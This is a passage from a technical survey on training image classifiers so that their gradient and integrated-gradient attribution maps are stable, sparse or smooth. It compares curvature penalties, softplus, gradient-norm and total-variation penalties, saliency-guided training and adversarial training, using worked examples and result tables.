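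The alteration has a length of about 0.014. With $b = 10$, the bound allows the gradient to change by at most $5 \times 0.014 \approx 0.07$, and it does change by 0.07. With $b = 1000$, the bound rises to 7, and the map flips as it did for the true maximum.

The functions whose maps flip have the smallest Hessian norm at the original image, so a penalty computed only at that image would penalise the sharp maximum less than the smooth one. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) raise the same concern in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* about penalties at training images, which lower curvature at those points but not everywhere.

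Smoothing also changes the classifier. Suppose both pixels have brightness 0.25. Without smoothing, class A's score is the maximum, 0.25, which is below class B's fixed score of 0.3, so the label is B. Smoothing with $b = 10$ raises class A's score to 0.319, and the label becomes A.

### Getting usable second derivatives from a ReLU network

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so a logit's Hessian is zero at almost every image and undefined where the linear pieces meet. A penalty on the Hessian would therefore almost always be zero, even if the attribution maps were unstable.

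Log-probabilities are different. The log-probability of class $k$ is $z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z$ holds the logits, and the second term is curved even when the logits are linear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* computes its maps from log-probabilities partly for this reason, since an attack then has second derivatives to follow without any change to the network. For the cross-entropy loss, the Hessian inside a linear piece is

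$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and column $k$ of $W$ is the gradient of logit $k$.

This matrix contains the curvature of the softmax function but leaves out the kinks. For the two-pixel classifier at the original image, its only non-zero entry is 0.247, which predicts a change of about 0.0025 in the gradient of the loss. The gradient actually goes from $(-0.448, 0)$ to $(0, -0.448)$. Joo, Jeong and colleagues, in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, also point out that the loss of a ReLU network still isn't differentiable everywhere.

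Replacing ReLU with softplus does bring the kinks in:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac1\beta \ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

The slope of softplus lies between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so ReLU's sharp corner becomes a bend that widens as $\beta$ falls. In the two-pixel network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, replacing ReLU with softplus gives exactly $f_b$ with $b = \beta$.

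Developers can replace ReLU with softplus before or after training. In their 2019 work on manipulated maps, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed using softplus only to compute the map and keeping ReLU for the prediction. This method is closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. It was about as robust as SmoothGrad and needed much less computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed maps directly, but with less success than against unsmoothed maps.

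However, the map then describes a different function from the one that made the prediction, and the two can differ a lot. When *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* replaced the activations of a trained ResNet-50 with smooth ones, the maps hardly changed under attack, but accuracy on the ten classes of ImageNette fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance. Training with the smooth activation from the start gave 75% accuracy and still made the maps much more stable.

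### Estimating the norm without building the matrix

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Hessian with respect to the image has more than 22 billion entries. Computing it takes one backward pass per row. Chen, Guo and colleagues used the exact Hessian norm as a baseline for R2ET and describe computing it as very time-consuming.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues instead draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One backward pass gives the gradient $g(x)$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives a single number, $v^\top g(x)$. Differentiating that number with respect to the image takes one more pass and gives $Hv$. On average, the squared length of this vector is the squared Frobenius norm:

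$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_j v_k] = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

The last step holds because $\mathbb{E}[v_j v_k]$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. In their tests, a single random vector gave a relative error of only about 6%, and averaging over a batch of images reduced it further, so one vector per image was enough for training.

### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

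Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the spectral norm and keep ReLU. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), uses the loss Hessian $\tilde H$ given above:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta) + \beta\, s\, \xi_{\max}(\tilde H)\,\big]$$

Here $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty (unrelated to the softplus parameter), and $s$ brings the penalty to the same scale as the loss. Finding the eigenvalue takes little computation because $\tilde H = BB^\top$, where $B$ has one column per class, and the much smaller matrix $B^\top B$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, $B^\top B$ is 10 by 10, while $\tilde H$ is 3,072 by 3,072.

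Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The table gives the area under the curve of top-20 intersection against budget, with budget on a logarithmic scale, so a map that never changed would score 3. The gradient maps here are multiplied by the image.

| Training | Gradient, top-k attack | IG, top-k attack | Gradient, targeted attack | IG, targeted attack |
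|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| SSR | 0.68 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| IG-NORM | 1.55 | 1.99 | 2.56 | 2.74 |

SSR improved on natural training in every column, but its scores remained far from 3. IG-NORM produced much more stable maps but reached only 49.5% accuracy on the training images, compared with 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found that IG-NORM converged slowly and was sensitive to the starting weights, and they reported the best of several attempts.

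The comparison with adversarial training is also less favourable to SSR than it looks. Wang and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 but trained against alterations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25, a tiny fraction of the size of those used in the attacks. They noticed that adversarial training gave much steadier maps when they rescaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

SSR's gains may be modest because its penalty misses the kinks. At the original two-pixel image, the penalty is 0.247 both for $\max(x_1,x_2)$, whose map flips, and for the linear classifier $x_1$, whose map never changes. Training can also lower the penalty by making the network more confident, because $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. Raising $\beta$ did not reliably improve top-k intersection, and accuracy on the training images fell from 81% at $\beta = 0.3$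 to 62% at $\beta = 0.9$.

### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues combine three ways of lowering curvature. They train with softplus, add weight decay (the ordinary penalty on large weights), and penalise the estimated Frobenius norm of the winning class's Hessian:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

The sum runs over the training images, $\ell_0$ is the usual loss, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They justify weight decay and softplus by bounding the Hessian of a fully connected network. The bound grows with the norms of the layers' weights and is proportional to the softplus parameter $\beta$. For ReLU networks, where $\beta$ is effectively infinite, they derive a separate bound based on the weights and the number of kinks between two images.

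A small $\beta$ alone does not guarantee low curvature, because larger weights can cancel its effect. For example, $f_{1000}(x) = \tfrac{1}{100} f_{10}(100x)$, so a network with $\beta = 10$ can reproduce the much sharper $f_{1000}$ exactly by scaling its first layer up and its last layer down. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues checked the weights of their trained networks and found that training had not rescaled them in this way.

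They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. For some of these combinations, the table shows the Pearson correlation between each test image's gradient maps before and after adding Gaussian noise to the image. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the brightness range, or about 6 grey levels.

| Weight decay | Activation | $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
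|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 0 | Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| 0 | Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0 | 85.60% | 0.61 |
| 0 | Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | $10^{-6}$ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | $10^{-6}$ | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | $10^{-4}$ | 86.54% | 0.88 |

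Softplus with $\beta = 10$ made little difference until the Hessian penalty was added. With the penalty at $10^{-6}$, the correlation was 0.73 with or without weight decay, so weight decay improved accuracy but not stability in that setting. Combining softplus, weight decay and the Hessian penalty raised the correlation of IG maps from 0.53 to 0.82. Stronger penalties made the maps more stable but eventually reduced accuracy, to 82.72% at $\zeta = 10^{-2}$.

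These results are for random noise, whereas the theory covers the worst alteration an attacker could find. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change in the gradient is about $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$, so the penalty applies to almost exactly the quantity that the test measures. The experiments did not include attacks that alter the image in the direction the Hessian stretches most, which an attacker would choose.

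### A small Hessian can come from a small gradient

Puzzlingly, a larger Hessian norm came with a higher correlation in one comparison from the same experiments. With a weight decay of 0.005, softplus at $\beta = 10$ and no Hessian penalty, the average Hessian norm was 9.5 and the correlation 0.64. With no weight decay and a penalty of $10^{-6}$, they were 21.5 and 0.73.

Joo and colleagues' explanation is that the Hessian norm and the plain distance between two gradients depend on scale, like the 1-norm in Robust Attribution Regularization. Multiplying the last layer of a network by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies both quantities by $\alpha$ but leaves the predicted labels and the direction of each gradient unchanged. For instance, scaling $\max(x_1,x_2)$ by 0.1 reduces the distance between its two gradients from 1.41 to 0.14, but the attribution map still reverses. The classification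 loss limits such shrinking to some extent because smaller logits make the network less confident. However, when Joo and colleagues trained a small two-dimensional example with a term favouring less confident predictions, the distance shrank while the two gradients still pointed in very different directions.

They therefore measure the angle between the gradients:

$$\Gamma_{\cos} = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big)\Big)$$

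This is 0.5 for the two-pixel maximum at any scale, and 0.0025 for the smoothed version with $b = 10$. Joo and colleagues prove that, for a small step of length $\epsilon$, $\Gamma_{\cos}$ is at most about $\epsilon\|H(x)\|_F / \|g(x+\delta)\|_2$. How much the map's direction can change thus depends on the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient.

Their method, local gradient alignment, penalises both the angle and the distance:

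$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma_{\cos} + \lambda_2\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2\big]$$

At each training step, the program draws one random $\delta$ within the pixel budget instead of searching for the worst one. It treats $g(x)$ as fixed and adjusts the weights only through $g(x+\delta)$, which speeds up training by about 25%. Because the method compares gradients at two points, it can detect a kink between them. It also works with ReLU, since the gradient of a ReLU network still depends on its weights. But the experiments used softplus with $\beta = 3$ for every network.

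The distance term limits the influence of the cosine term. When Joo and colleagues gave the cosine term a large weight, some networks produced maps that highlighted edges regardless of the image. Those maps were extremely stable but did poorly on the insertion test, which adds pixels to an empty image in order of their attribution scores.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Similarity is the cosine between gradient maps before and after adding random noise of up to 16 grey levels to the image. Insertion is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are restored in the order given by the map. In the last column, that order comes from the map of an attacked image. The targeted attack changes the image by up to 2 grey levels to push its map towards the shape of a picture frame.

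| Data set | Penalty | Accuracy | Similarity | Insertion | Insertion after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| | Hessian | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| | Distance only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| | Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| | Hessian | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
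| | Distance only | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| | Distance and cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty has the best score in every column except accuracy. Most of its gain in similarity over the Hessian penalty comes from the plain distance, though, and the cosine term adds only 0.02 to 0.03. Joo and colleagues chose the settings with the highest similarity among those that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On ImageNet-100, the Hessian penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so differences in penalty strength may account for part of its lower similarity score.

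Insertion scores also depend on how well each network classifies partly empty images, so the drop in score under attack is more informative than the score itself. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the unpenalised network's score by 9.1 points and lowered the score of the network with both penalty terms by 4.5. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 10.0 and 8.2 points, a much smaller improvement.

On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Joo and colleagues also tested ART, Singh and colleagues' method of training on attacked images. Its similarity under noise was 0.837, below the plain distance penalty's 0.881, but its insertion score after an attack was slightly higher, at 34.0 against 33.4. So a ranking based on random noise may not hold under attack. The combined penalty scored highest on both measures, with 0.895 and 35.8.

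### Limiting curvature everywhere

Srinivas and colleagues also divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, but they limit this ratio through the network's design instead of measuring it at training images. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, they show that the ratio for the whole chain is at most a sum over the layers, where each term is a layer's own ratio multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A similar bound holds for full networks. Linear layers have no curvature and softplus has a ratio of at most $\beta$, so it is enough to control the softplus parameters and how much each layer can stretch its input.

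They rescale the convolutional and fully connected layers so that these cannot lengthen any vector. Doing the same to batch normalisation, which standardises the activations within the network, made training diverge or fail, so they let each such layer stretch its input by up to a learned factor $\gamma_j$. The penalty is then

$$\lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log\gamma_j$$

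It involves neither images nor second derivatives, and when it reaches zero the network is linear.

Ordinary softplus is unsuitable for very small $\beta$ because its value at zero is $\log 2/\beta$. This offset accumulates from layer to layer, so Srinivas and colleagues subtract it. In the two-pixel example with $b = 10$, this lowers the output from 0.574 to 0.505, close to the original 0.51. As $b$ approaches zero, the centred function becomes $(x_1+x_2)/2$, the linear classifier whose map never changes. On real images, they report that their networks have much lower curvature and more stable gradients than standard networks, with similar accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* lowers curvature without a penalty, by raising the learning rate.

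## Which penalties make attribution maps sparse or smooth?

A stable attribution map can still be hard to read if its high scores are scattered over the whole image. Some training methods therefore try to make maps more readable by concentrating the attribution on fewer pixels or by giving neighbouring pixels similar scores.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

The oldest of these penalties is the squared length of the input gradient of the loss:

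$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\|_2^2 \,\big]$$

Drucker and LeCun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1992 to help digit classifiers generalise. They called the method double backpropagation because one backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the image and a second differentiates that gradient with respect to the weights.

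Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the penalty to defend networks against attacks and to clean up their maps. They were wary of smoothing maps after training, because a smoothed map may hide a network's sensitivity to background pixels from the user, while an attacker can still exploit it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters. The input gradients of the penalised networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but the researchers judged this by eye and made no quantitative claim. They measured the effects of attacks on the predictions but didn't test attacks on the maps. In one test, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a wrong label chosen in advance. When the attack targeted the penalised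 MNIST network, people agreed with the wrong label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the normally trained network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Such attacks follow the gradient, so the MNIST result is indirect evidence that the penalised network's gradients correspond to recognisable strokes.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that in a ReLU network, a penalty on the gradient of a score sends no training signal to the biases, the constants that help determine where each ReLU unit switches on. The penalty can change the weights, but it can't move these switching points away from an image by adjusting the biases. The loss gradient used by Ross and Doshi-Velez also depends on the class probabilities, so their penalty does send the biases some signal.

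*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) tracks derivatives during the forward pass and penalises their size at every layer, which avoids double backpropagation. The largest input gradients of an ordinary ReLU network were nearly three times as large as those of a network trained this way.

### Why the choice of norm matters

Suppose two networks have the gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ at the same two-pixel image. The squared 2-norm is 25 for both, so Drucker and LeCun's penalty doesn't distinguish them. The 1-norms are 7 and 5, so a 1-norm penalty favours the network that uses a single pixel.

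The two penalties differ most in how they treat small scores. The derivative of $g^2$ is $2g$, so the penalty pushes a score less as it approaches zero, and many small scores remain. The derivative of $|g|$ is 1 for any positive $g$, so the push stays constant until the score reaches zero.

The 1-norm of a gradient depends on its scale as well as its sparsity, so a lower 1-norm doesn't always mean a sparser map. For example, the gradient $(2, 2)$ spreads attribution evenly over two pixels, but its 1-norm of 4 is lower than the 5 of $(5, 0)$. The Gini index depends only on each pixel's share of the total, so it is 0 for $(2, 2)$ and 0.5 for $(5, 0)$, the maximum for two pixels.

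For this reason, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, rewarded a high Gini index directly. They tested this on health records instead of images, using training sets of 100 patients to predict ten-year survival. The resulting networks were sparser and more accurate than those trained with 1-norm penalties on the weights or gradients. They computed the Gini index on each feature's average attribution over all patients, which encourages the network to use the same few measurements for everyone. In photographs the object can be anywhere, so an image version would have to compute the index separately for each picture.

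### From a cost on the alteration to a penalty on the map

Adversarial training can have the same effect as a gradient penalty without differentiating a gradient. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, start with an attacker who may alter the image by any $\delta$ but has to pay a cost $h(\delta)$. Let $g = \nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)$. For small alterations, the loss at $x+\delta$ is about $\ell(x,y;\theta) + \delta^\top g$, so

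$$\max_\delta \big\{ \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta) - h(\delta) \big\} \;\approx\; \ell(x,y;\theta) + \max_\delta \big\{ \delta^\top g - h(\delta) \big\} \;=\; \ell(x,y;\theta) + h^*(g)$$

The function $h^*$ is the convex conjugate of $h$. It gives the attacker's greatest gain, after subtracting $h$, when the gradient is $g$. Training against this attacker is therefore approximately the same as training on the original image with the penalty $h^*(g)$.

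The usual pixel budget lets the attacker change each pixel freely by up to $\epsilon$ and forbids larger changes. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and gradient $g = (3, 4)$, the attacker raises both pixels by 0.01 and gains $0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07$. With $g = (5, 0)$, the gain is only 0.05. In general, the gain is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The IG penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues reduces to the same expression when a single gradient replaces the integral. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.01, the attacker gains 0.05 in both cases, and training no longer favours the sparse gradient.

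A developer can thus choose the penalty first and work out the matching cost:

| What the attacker may do | Penalty on the gradient | Expected map |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ | Few pixels |
| Change each block $S$ of pixels by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\sum_S \|g_S\|_2$ | Few blocks |
| Change each pixel by $\epsilon_1$ for free, then pay $(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\epsilon_1)^2/(4\epsilon_2)$ | $\epsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \epsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$ (elastic net) | Few pixels, in a steadier pattern |

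Suppose four pixels are split into two blocks of two. The gradients $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 4, 0)$ have the same 1-norm, 7, and the same Gini index. But the block lengths sum to 5 for the first gradient and $3 + 4 = 7$ for the second, so the block penalty favours attribution concentrated in fewer blocks. It doesn't favour sparsity within a block, since $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have length 5.

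A penalty that varies from pixel to pixel produces a target loss. Using records of where experts looked in photographs of birds, Gong and colleagues raised the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the model's attribution maps and in the experts' gaze maps from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, but the map in these experiments is the gradient of the correct class's probability $p_y$. For cross-entropy, $\nabla_x \ell = -\nabla_x p_y / p_y$, so the two gradients differ only in sign and scale and have the same Gini index.

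The approximation is less secure, since its error is only known to be at most $M\|\delta\|_2^2/2$, where $M$ is the largest curvature of the loss. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 gives $\delta$ a Euclidean length of 3.9, so the bound is about $7.5M$, which is small only if the curvature is low. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that, for two-layer ReLU networks and a closely related objective, the 1-norm term appears in the limit of large networks, large data sets and small budgets.

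### Tests of the sparse and grouped maps

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on ImageNette. In most experiments they found the alteration $\delta$ in a single step, because the linear approximation gives a formula for the best $\delta$. For the pixel budget, the best $\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient.

The last column of the table shows DiffROAR, which tests whether the map ranks useful pixels above useless ones. The experimenters remove either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels from all images, train a new classifier on each version, and compare the two accuracies. A higher DiffROAR means that removing the highest-scored pixels reduced accuracy more, relative to removing the lowest-scored ones.

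| Training | Strength | Accuracy | Gini index | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | – | 89.0% | 46.5% | 1.81 |
| Pixel budget (1-norm) | 0.01 | 90.5% | 56.7% | 2.95 |
| | 0.05 | 84.1% | 62.0% | 2.12 |
| | 0.10 | 78.9% | 65.5% | 1.97 |
| Block budget | 0.10 | 86.8% | 50.1% | 2.57 |
| | 0.50 | 87.6% | 49.2% | 1.32 |
| | 1.00 | 83.8% | 52.7% | 0.40 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.05 | 87.7% | 57.4% | 3.24 |
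| | 0.05 and 0.05 | 84.7% | 61.8% | 2.11 |

All the penalties made the maps sparser, as intended, but sparser maps were not always more informative. As the pixel budget grew from 0.01 to 0.10, the Gini index rose by nine points, while DiffROAR fell by a third and accuracy by almost 12 points. With the two larger block budgets, DiffROAR was lower than with natural training. The smallest pixel budget seems like the best choice because it improved all three measures. However, the DiffROAR differences are only one or two percentage points, and the results have no error bars.

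Another experiment used artificial images in which the designers knew which pixels distinguish the classes. After natural training, the maps highlighted 44% of those pixels, and 16% of all highlighted pixels were correct. With the elastic net penalty, the figures were 66% and 31%. When the rest of the object, which shows only where it is, also counted as correct, the penalised maps had lower precision and recall than the maps from natural training. The penalised maps were sparser partly because they left out those areas.

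Unlike most work on readable maps, this study included an attribution attack. The attack altered images, within a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, to reduce the overlap between the top 40% of pixels in the maps before and after. Networks trained with any of the three penalties kept much more of their maps than a naturally trained network did, even one whose maps were smoothed with SmoothGrad. The elastic net and block penalties did slightly better than the 1-norm. However, the test is lenient, because two unrelated maps would share about 40% of their top pixels. The comparison also left out every penalty designed for attribution robustness.

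Gong and colleagues tested a different kind of stability by training each network twice, the second time with new random starting weights and about 1,000 of the 9,469 training images replaced. With natural training, the two runs gave noticeably different maps. The penalties made the maps more alike, and the elastic net made them most alike.

Adding the penalty directly to the loss, with double backpropagation, did not produce clean maps in these experiments. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. It may also be because adversarial training computes the loss at an altered image, which may lie on the other side of a kink, while the direct penalty uses only the gradient at the original image. The evidence is a handful of pictures without measurements, and Ross and Doshi-Velez did get cleaner-looking maps from a direct penalty on their smaller networks. Training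 with random noise instead of an attack also cleaned up the maps, but much less than adversarial training did.

### Masking the pixels with low gradients

If a pixel has a gradient close to zero, a user will assume that the network ignores it. Saliency-guided training, which Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) proposed in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tries to make that assumption true. At each training step, the program computes the input gradient, replaces the $k$ pixel values with the lowest gradients by random values, and runs the altered image $\tilde x$ through the network. The loss is

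$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The second term is small if the output stays the same without the masked pixels. The gradient serves only to choose which pixels to mask, so the loss doesn't measure the map itself. In the image experiments, $\lambda$ was 1 and the program masked half of the values.

The two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows what saliency-guided training adds to a gradient penalty. At $(0.51, 0.50)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the program replaces the second pixel with a random brightness between 0 and 1. The new value exceeds 0.51 and raises the output in 49% of cases, so the loss reflects the second pixel's influence even though its gradient is zero. For the linear classifiers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the extra loss term is zero because the program masks the pixel that the classifier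 ignores. Saliency-guided training can thus favour reliance on fewer pixels, but it does not identify the right ones. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water, the masked half may well contain the bird, and training would then teach the network to ignore the bird.

Ismail and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, averaging over five runs:

| Data set | Network | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, saliency-guided |
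|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| BIRD (260 species) | VGG-16 | 96.6% | 96.9% |

The maps looked cleaner on all three, with most gradients near zero and a few far from it. The only numerical test of the image maps was a deletion test on MNIST, which blackened the highest-scored pixels first and tracked accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve fell from 3,360 to 1,818 (lower is better). Using the method only to fine-tune an ordinary network gave 2,259. Black is the normal background of a digit, but no replacement colour is known to be uninformative in the photographs, so Ismail and colleagues did not repeat the test on them.

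The test compares two different networks, so accuracy may fall faster either because the map is better at finding the important pixels or because the network depends on fewer pixels and fails sooner when they are removed. The training encourages the network to depend on fewer pixels. Ismail and colleagues did not attack the maps or measure how much they change between similar images.

*Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) later combined the method with adversarial training for medical images, and *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applied it to medical classifiers for small devices. In *SaliencyDecor* (2026), Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues argue that masking leaves one cause of noise in place, because when several internal features carry the same information, the network can spread its weight, and with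 it the gradient, over all of them. Their method removes correlations within groups of 64 features, penalises any that remain, and masks only a quarter of the pixels.

On MNIST, the area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 for natural training, 4,459 for saliency-guided training and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. Saliency-guided training thus reduced the area by 17%, compared with 46% in the original comparison. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.6% to 92.8%, a larger loss than Ismail and colleagues found. SaliencyDecor reached 95.1%, but removing correlations without the masking gave only 81.4%. The maps were again tested numerically only on MNIST, and not under attribution attacks.

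*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) also uses the network's own gradient map to divide the image into foreground and background. It penalises variation in the background part of the map and rewards dependence on the foreground. Because the division comes from the network, this method too could mistake a misleading background for the object.

### Smoothness between neighbouring pixels

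Sparsity says nothing about arrangement. In a row of four pixels, the maps $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ have the same 1-norm and the same Gini index, but the second is easier to read. Erion and colleagues penalise the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbours:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |A_{i+1,j} - A_{i,j}| + |A_{i,j+1} - A_{i,j}|$$

Total variation is 3 for the first map and 1 for the second. Penalizing it can also work against sparsity, because the map $(0, 0, 4, 0)$ has a total variation of 8, while $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with the same 1-norm, has a total variation of 0.

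Their map $A$ comes from expected gradients, a version of IG that averages over many baselines instead of using a black image:

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^0,\,t}\left[ (x_i - x^0_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + t\,(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The baseline $x^0$ is a random training image and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black object. Expected gradients avoids this. It also requires less computation during training, because the program draws one baseline and one point on the path for each image instead of approximating the whole integral. The estimate for a single image is very noisy, but the errors average out over many training steps. Before computing the total variation, the program divides each map by its standard deviation to remove the effect of scale.

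On CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues trained a VGG-16 and chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest maps while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. The maps became visibly smoother and often followed the object better. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%, but on images with strong Gaussian noise, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Penalising the total variation of the plain gradient did not give the same protection.

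Much of this benefit depended on accepting the loss of accuracy. When the allowed loss was 1% instead of 10%, the penalised network reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images, but its advantage under noise was modest, and the penalty on plain gradients did about as well. On MNIST, the same 1% limit gave 98.4% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary network, and the two kinds of penalty again protected about equally well against noise.

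For ImageNet, Erion and colleagues fine-tuned an existing VGG-16. One pass through the training images lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%, and a further quarter of a pass with twice the penalty lowered it to 67.4%. The maps looked clearer with expected gradients, the method used in training, and also with IG and the plain gradient. In the noise experiments, Erion and colleagues measured only whether the predictions stayed correct. They did not compare the maps before and after the noise or test attribution attacks, so it is unknown whether the smoother maps are also harder to manipulate.

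## Does ordinary adversarial training already give clean and stable attributions?

A developer who already trains a network against attacks on its predicted label may not need an explanation penalty. In most comparisons so far, adversarial training alone made attribution maps more stable than natural training did. It also doesn't require differentiating a gradient or tuning a penalty weight.

Ordinary adversarial training usually makes attribution maps sparser and steadier under random noise. But it doesn't guarantee that a map withstands an attack, and some of the sparsity can come from the classifier ignoring pixels that help accuracy.

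### A stable map gives a stable score, but not the reverse

Singh and colleagues use completeness to connect the two kinds of robustness. Let $A$ be a complete map, such as IG from a fixed baseline, so that its scores add up to the class score minus the baseline's score. For an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$, the baseline's score cancels, which gives

$$|f(x) - f(x')| = \Big|\sum_i A_i(x) - \sum_i A_i(x')\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |A_i(x) - A_i(x')| = \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1$$

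If no perturbation within the budget changes the map much, the score can't change much either. In the two-pixel example, class A leads class B by 0.21 and class B's score is constant, so an attacker would have to change class A's IG map by at least 0.21 in total to change the label.

Adversarial training limits only the change in the score, which can stay small while large attribution changes at different pixels cancel. Between $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$, for example, the score stays the same but the two IG maps differ by 1.02. Explanation penalties would be unnecessary only if the inequality ran the other way, so that a small change in the score guaranteed a small change in the attributions.

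Plain gradients aren't complete, so even the first direction fails for them. The linear classifier $x_1$ has the same gradient map, $(1, 0)$, for every image, although its score changes with the brightness of the first pixel.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and Chen and colleagues both prove that adversarial training is equivalent to training with the IG penalty for one-layer networks. The equivalence doesn't extend to deep networks. Singh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered top-k intersection on SVHN from 60% to 40%.

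### Gradients that look like the image

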